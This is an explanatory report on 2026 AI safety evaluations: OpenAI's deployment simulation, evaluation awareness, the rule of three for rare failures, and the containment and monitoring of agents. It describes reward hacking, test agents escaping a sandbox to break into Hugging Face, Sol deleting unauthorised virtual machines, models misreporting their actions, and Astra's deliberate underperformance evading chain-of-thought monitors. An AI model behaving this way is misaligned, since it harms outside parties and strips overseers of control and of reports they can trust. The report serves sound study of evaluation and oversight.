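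The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and it did not significantly outperform either of the simpler forecasts. After the release, but before looking at the results, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set, which clearly outperformed the difficult prompts. They then found a mistake in their calculations that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it reduced the lead to borderline statistical significance. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say the corrected result does not count as confirmation. Their openness makes the study more trustworthy, but no one has yet shown that forecasts made wholly before a release are better than the simple alternatives.

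### The 21-fold error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, it was forecast to almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the true rate was about 21 times the forecast.

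To find the cause of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again, using conversations that people had actually had with it. Because the model and the users' requests were the same as in public use, any remaining difference in the rates had to come mainly from the simulated surroundings, such as the software that ran the model or the way its tools responded. The original forecast had used older conversations, so comparing it with the rerun isolated the effect of using them.

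Flaws in the test's surroundings caused most of the error for calculator hacking and for most of the other badly predicted categories. With perfect surroundings, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since changed. Such differences could plausibly affect calculator hacking, which is a misuse of the browser, because a model can misuse a tool only in the ways that its surroundings allow.

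This is an unusual case of testing a version that differs from the released one. The test used the right weights and realistic requests, but a mismatch in the layers around the model made the forecast useless for one category. A red-teamer or outside laboratory that tests a model through a different interface faces the same risk, and usually has no public data to check for the error.

Calculator hacking is also the only case showing that the audit, the step that looks for unlisted misbehaviour, can work. When the researchers retrospectively audited a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit of public conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, so the researchers could not use that release to test whether the simulation would have given a warning.

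### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to classify each one. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from traditional tests and 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

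The detector often pointed to crude clues, such as exam-style questions or requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These percentages show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked to, but not that it wondered unprompted whether it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. Recognising a test was also easier for the detector than for a model in the middle of a task, because the detector saw the whole record.

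Two other measurements relate more directly to behaviour. Both use the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. They found it in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

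The model identified the test in nearly every case when asked, but mentioned it much less often unprompted. Another monitor judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. It relied on the chain of thought, which may be incomplete or misleading. To establish a cause, researchers have to change a model's belief about being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

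In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. This is the best reason to think that awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Some of the researchers came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and others from OpenAI, so the work is only partly independent. The scenarios were also designed to elicit misconduct, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary conversation.

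Working outside OpenAI, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) developed the method of asking models to classify records as tests or real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, they reported that leading models from several companies did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The ability is therefore not unique to GPT-5.2, although the near-perfect detection in OpenAI's study partly reflects how artificial its traditional tests looked.

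Deployment simulation reduces the problem because its prompts come from real users, but small clues that it is a test can remain. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant explained that models may mention a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This also happens in real use, so if every tool worked smoothly in a simulation, models would suspect a test less often than they do in real use.

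The difference between simulations and other tests persisted in a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable. Sol hardly ever reasoned about being graded in simulated deployments, but did so far more often in some other tests, particularly programming tasks that were impossible to complete. It also reasoned about being graded slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suggests treating tests that prompt this reasoning much like tests whose questions a model has already seen in training. That is sensible, but it means that good results on some of the tests designed to catch deception deserve less trust.

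### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even with realistic prompts, a simulation can miss rare failures if it includes too few conversations. Suppose a chatbot fails catastrophically in an average of one in 10 million conversations. The chance that a million simulated conversations all avoid the failure is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90.5%, so a simulation of that size has only about a 10% chance of containing the failure even once. The developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

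If a developer tests *n* independent conversations and sees no failures, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the true failure rate, *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p* and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p* is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

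After a million conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3 in a million. That would be reassuring for a small product, but OpenAI's estimate of how many people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania implies that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If each of them had just one conversation a week, the test could not rule out 2,400 failures a week, though the true number might be zero.

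The rule makes three assumptions that favour the developer: the tested conversations are a random sample of future use, they are independent of one another, and the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in a million. If users start to do something new after the release, the old sample may provide no evidence about it.

An auditor needs more than one example to recognise a pattern of unknown misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for several new kinds existing at once. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, they could rule out only new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At one conversation per user per week, misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 23,000 times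 a week. For individual known behaviours, OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages.

Developers can improve their chances of finding failures by sampling more heavily from the kinds of conversation where they expect them. Suppose that all the failures in the first example occur in conversations about one topic, which makes up 1% of use. The failure rate within that topic is then 1 in 100,000, so a million conversations about it should contain about ten failures. The developer can multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It works only if someone correctly guesses where the failures are, and it cannot find failures that depend on an ability the older model lacked, because no old conversation requires that ability.

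For severe but rare harms, a search by skilled attackers (red-teaming) is therefore more useful than a random sample. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a supplement to red-teaming.

### When the model uses tools

A simulated text-only reply is harmless, but an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, may delete files or send messages. If testers let an unreleased agent repeat old tasks with real tools, it could do the damage they want to predict, and some tests in 2026 did reach outside systems. Taking the tools away would prevent this, but the test would no longer resemble real use.

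Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent tried to run a command or open a web page, this model wrote a plausible response. They tried this method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. To make the responses more convincing, they gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a collection of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to information on the network.

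The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to choose the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result may be worse for other kinds of tasks. A more capable model might also notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge, Sol picked the simulated record 42% of the time.

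Before Sol's public release, the simulation predicted that it would take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI was already using Sol internally, and found an increase of similar size when it monitored that use. In one case, a user had given permission to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a server). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

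The forecast was right, at least about the company's own use, and OpenAI published it. The company released Sol anyway, on the grounds that such behaviour was still rare, and advised users to supervise the model during long programming tasks. The commentator thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6* that Sol had problems with overriding users' restrictions and with lying. In the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe, forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, but the procedure sets no threshold for blocking a release. The simulation is contained like a laboratory test, but whether it can prevent a release depends on the managers who receive the results.

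### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI designed the method, chose the categories, supplied the conversations and judged the results with its own model. Registering the forecasts limited how far the company could adjust its claims afterwards, but did not make the study independent. The same model grades the simulated replies and the real ones, so if it misses a kind of deception in both, both numbers will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. This problem would remain even if another organisation repeated the calculations.

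This weakness may get worse. The grader often needs the chain of thought to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers excluded business accounts, software that uses the models through the API, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow OpenAI to improve its models with their conversations. They also excluded temporary chats, which people may well choose for sensitive subjects. Rates in these areas could be higher or lower.

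Unlike an ordinary test score, a forecast is compared with real use after release, but OpenAI did not manage this comparison for its next model, GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, included simulated rates but called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's behaviour in public use. It said it would prioritise such a check in future.

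In its April card, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break the rule against harassment. In its July card, it gave a figure of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet found no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of the apparent drop of more than 80% must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment.

Outsiders cannot repeat the study with the same data, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers had each of three GPT-5 models write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared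 with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. For a given misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models did better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

WildChat's predictions were better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that WildChat could even reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in public use. But about two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat is a reasonable basis for checking how a chatbot behaves in conversation but a poor one for checking agents, because prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely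 connected with agents as for the others.

Outside testers usually cannot see a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their analysis without showing it to the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to detect uncertainty that the model left out of its answer.

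A public collection also allows comparisons between companies, which do not share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and asked an OpenAI model to identify anything misaligned. Their ranking of the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, was almost identical to Petri's. Petri uses invented scenarios aimed at serious misconduct, so the agreement could mean ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks. It could also mean both methods mainly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open, and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

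Anyone can use WildChat to test a model that has already been released. To influence a release, an outside group would also need the candidate model and its surrounding software in advance, with enough time to run the simulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for such audits, in which third parties verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access". For deployment simulation, this access could include running the auditors' own grader on private conversations inside the company's systems. The auditors could then check the forecasts against real use without any user's data leaving the company.

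## Tests in 2026 that reached outside systems

The simulated tools that OpenAI used to forecast its agents' behaviour cannot damage anyone's computer. Other tests give agents real computers and rely on isolation to keep them away from outside systems. In July 2026 that isolation failed at OpenAI, and agents in a test broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers publish open-weight models and datasets. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed unauthorised actions by agents during training or tests. Containment is the clearest difference between a laboratory and the outside world, so a test in which agents break into another company has failed as a laboratory test, regardless of what its scores show about the model.

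### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests and had left out the filters that guard its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access.

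OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately began to exchange messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the benchmark's answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
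| July 5–8 | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected system and resumes its cyber tests |
| From July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data.

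Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

An open-weight model helped Hugging Face, the victim, analyse the attack. The company first tried hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. None of the stolen credentials in those records had to leave the company. The main attacker turned out to be an unreleased model that its own developer was testing. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted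 open-weight model.

### Why OpenAI did not stop it earlier

The team that saw the warning signs in May had not made their importance clear to the people who handled the July outage, who repaired the system without knowing that agents had been using it to communicate. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would catch new kinds of incident, because OpenAI improved them by studying this one.

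The test also encouraged the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents had a lot of computing time and no safe way to give up, so they tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI has since begun to reward models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping.

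The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Many had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they had read that the benchmark also checked how an agent found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The test was also no longer a valid measure of how well agents exploit programs, since an agent could obtain a correct flag without exploiting the intended one.

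Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' purpose was narrow, but some recognised that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued, while others saw the same problem and refused to take part. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

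Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their analysis covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May or the days after July 13, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI to explain why it failed to act sooner.

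### Agents and ordinary chat

The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about agents that can run programs, work for a long time and communicate with one another. A chatbot that only writes text could not have done it by itself. The incident provides no evidence about flattery, bad medical advice or other harms of conversation, which need separate tests.

Even for agents, the result does not apply directly to public products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. This is a large effect from outside the model's weights, but OpenAI measured it itself and on only one kind of task.

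A hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures if enough people use the product. As a hypothetical example, if an unguarded agent attacked something it shouldn't in 10% of tasks that call for a cyberattack, the guarded version would do so in 0.1%, or 100 times in 100,000 tasks. Most users never ask for a cyberattack, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, but the ExploitGym result cannot show how much lower.

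The break-in also provided evidence unavailable from contained tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run models on cyber ranges, which are artificial networks for practising attacks, and found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long and complex operations. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that such abilities also work against real systems. This evidence is useful, but obtaining it harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part.

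### Mistaken and deliberate internet access

Tests reached outside systems for different reasons. OpenAI meant to keep the ExploitGym agents offline, but they broke out. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

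Anthropic's incidents affected real companies whatever the models believed, but they are weaker evidence of misconduct by the models, because an agent that believes every company in an exercise is fictional has little reason to hold back. The models had reason to mistake the real world for a test and behave worse than they otherwise might, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave too well.

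Misconfiguration and misbehaviour can also occur together. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training found a configuration error that staff had made and used it to get out of an environment that should have been offline. It reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

In other cases, developers gave their agents internet access on purpose. Before the incidents, OpenAI disabled access for only some of its training and test tasks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began to restrict its newest models' access in October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions. When access is deliberate, correcting a network setting does not solve the problem, so the developer has to depend on the model's restraint, limits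 on what it may do online, and monitors that can interrupt it.

The TechRadar article is an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that may benefit from concern about such attacks. It counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author estimates the true number at more than 80. About half affected an outside party. In one case, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public collection of open-source software for the Python programming language. The article doesn't describe Meta's incidents or distinguish deliberate access from mistakes, so its totals can't show which is more common.

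Some developers took months to identify or report what their agents had done. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Many organisations keep security logs for only 90 days, so a late warning may reach a victim after the logs have been deleted.

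Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as separate from incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in the training and evaluation of advanced models.

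### Safe tests and realistic tests

An agent in a sealed environment cannot harm outsiders, but its behavior there does not show exactly how it would treat them. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in an "offline world" of saved web pages and simulated online services, where agents can learn to search, read and use applications. A copied website is less likely than a live one to present a changing price, an unexpected login request or an angry reply from a real person. These details matter for products such as Dots, OpenAI's agents that browse the web and use applications for people.

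Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". A copy of the web may not be good enough for the remaining tests. A developer could instead give the agent access to a few sites whose owners have agreed to take part, but such a test would still miss the variety of the public web.

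Complete separation is also expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically disconnecting data centres would mean stationing research teams at them around the world. He doubted the extra safety would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI instead kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication. When it had its own agents attack those services, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave limited internet access.

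Safeguards create a similar conflict, because testers have to remove a model's refusals and filters to measure the most harm it could do, but removing them makes any escape more dangerous. These tests therefore need stronger containment and closer monitoring than a public product does. OpenAI did the reverse in July, monitoring most of its staff's coding agents but not the models without these safeguards that were practising cyberattacks.

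### Pauses and safety cases for training

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work in stages. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, both because of the incident and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber abilities.

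Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. When a monitor flags a likely serious violation, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

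The escape on September 20 led to another pause, this time of OpenAI's most advanced training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents search for ways out of its research environment. It resumed training on October 1. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. They did find ways to escape from virtual machines and to communicate when they should have been isolated.

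That claim depends on the monitors. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

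The search also exposed a flaw in Brotli, an open-source data compression library that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so products that used the released version remained vulnerable even though the fix was public. The developers have since released updated versions.

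OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, to decide whether its most advanced training and tests can go ahead. Developers have more often discussed safety cases for deployment. The July incident is a good reason to require them earlier. Agents were already communicating without permission during training in May, so a review held only before public release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

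In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can advance. Containment matters most in the first stage, when the company knows least about the model's behaviour. The safety case for training includes red-teaming with large amounts of computing power, and the results can count against it. But OpenAI prepares the case itself, and its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the decisions.

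### The federal incident practices

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian cyber-defence body. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov. The term does not indicate how capable a particular model is.

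National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the document's central term, "SI control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the definition of an incident. Some of Anthropic's cases may not, if a model followed its instructions on a network that people had connected by mistake.

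The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should assume that agents will often find weaknesses, limit them to approved network addresses and store monitoring records where the agents cannot reach them. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents and check that the improved controls would have caught the original behaviour, for example by replaying it. They should also notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including organisations that were not the final target.

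These recommendations address several of OpenAI's failures in July, especially its decision to resume testing before it understood what had happened, but they are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise companies to begin or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The people who decide may therefore also be those who want the run to proceed. The agencies also recommend independent auditors but do not require them. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits.

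The TechRadar article objects that the practices address developers, while none of the outside victims it lists was training or testing an agent at the time. The document tells developers to notify victims but gives victims little help in detecting an attack themselves.

NIST plans to fill some of the gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November that the agency would revise its general guidance on computer incidents and might add a part on harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind this plan warned that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. Congress is considering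 a narrower but binding Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident.

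## GPT-6 Astra, released with limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra, held back

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, but restricted the cyber abilities it had found in testing. Later that month it dropped plans to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding in internal tests that the model misreported its own actions and exceeded what users had authorised. These decisions are strong evidence that test results can determine whether and how a model is released. But OpenAI set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made both decisions itself.

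### The Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and guides what the company does when a model reaches them. For cyberattacks the highest level is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it:

- The model can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
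- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack against hardened targets from start to finish.

A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about. A hardened system has extra defences.

A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before launch. OpenAI may still release the model once it judges that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Meta's framework was stricter because it ruled out release at its "high" level. For Astra, the safeguards had to stop malicious users and contain the model if it took unauthorised actions on its own. It could do so while only employees were using it, so OpenAI needed some of the safeguards long before launch.

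### How OpenAI reached the rating

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Axios also reported that OpenAI intended to release Astra eventually, so even before the assessment was complete, the company was treating only the timing and limits of the release as undecided.

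OpenAI gave the definite rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

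OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, after 29 hours Astra broke into a copy of the browser that lacked some of the commercial version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

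In a partial check by Irregular, the outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's own expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results could support a lower rating, although Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does. Another company might have decided that Astra fell just short of the threshold. OpenAI's more cautious reading delayed its launch and added to its costs, which makes the rating more believable than a reassuring one would be. But a Critical rating also advertises a model's capability, so the choice was not entirely against the company's interests.

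### What the public received

OpenAI began the release on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, but a few days between steps is only long enough to notice obvious or frequent faults.

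The public version refuses most advanced cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified defenders, it completed 92%. With the same access, Astra fully completed 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work before extending that access through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI could set different limits for different customers because it hosts the model.

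OpenAI tested the refusals with prompts designed to get round them. The public model refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, against 59% for Sol. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the prompts came from automated attackers that had practised on earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested the full set of safeguards, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's internal team did find new ones, which the company then addressed. That team could read Astra's chain of thought and the company's confidential safeguard policies, which probably made its attacks easier to refine. The outside groups could see which safeguard had blocked a request, which ordinary customers cannot.

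OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without permission. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The monitor can also act too late, because it runs alongside the model and does not approve each action in advance.

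### Unfavourable results that did not stop Astra

OpenAI released Astra even though some of its results were worse than those of earlier models. On launch day, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In one test, researchers told each model to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra trying to underperform in secret.

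This weakness could undermine any capability threshold, since a model could stay below it by failing tests deliberately. There is no evidence that Astra did this without instructions, and deliberate failure can't have lowered its cyber rating, because Astra reached the highest level. The weakness matters more for biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical, and for AI self-improvement, where it rated the model below High.

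Another weakness of the biology tests was that some of their pass marks were too new for outsiders to have debated them before OpenAI used them. OpenAI had retired two of its three tests for the Critical level and added three new ones, whose pass marks it called preliminary. Astra stayed below the marks on the remaining test and the three new ones. OpenAI had good reason to change the tests, because in one of the old ones some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a label left in the software. It had also begun work on the replacements before it tested Astra.

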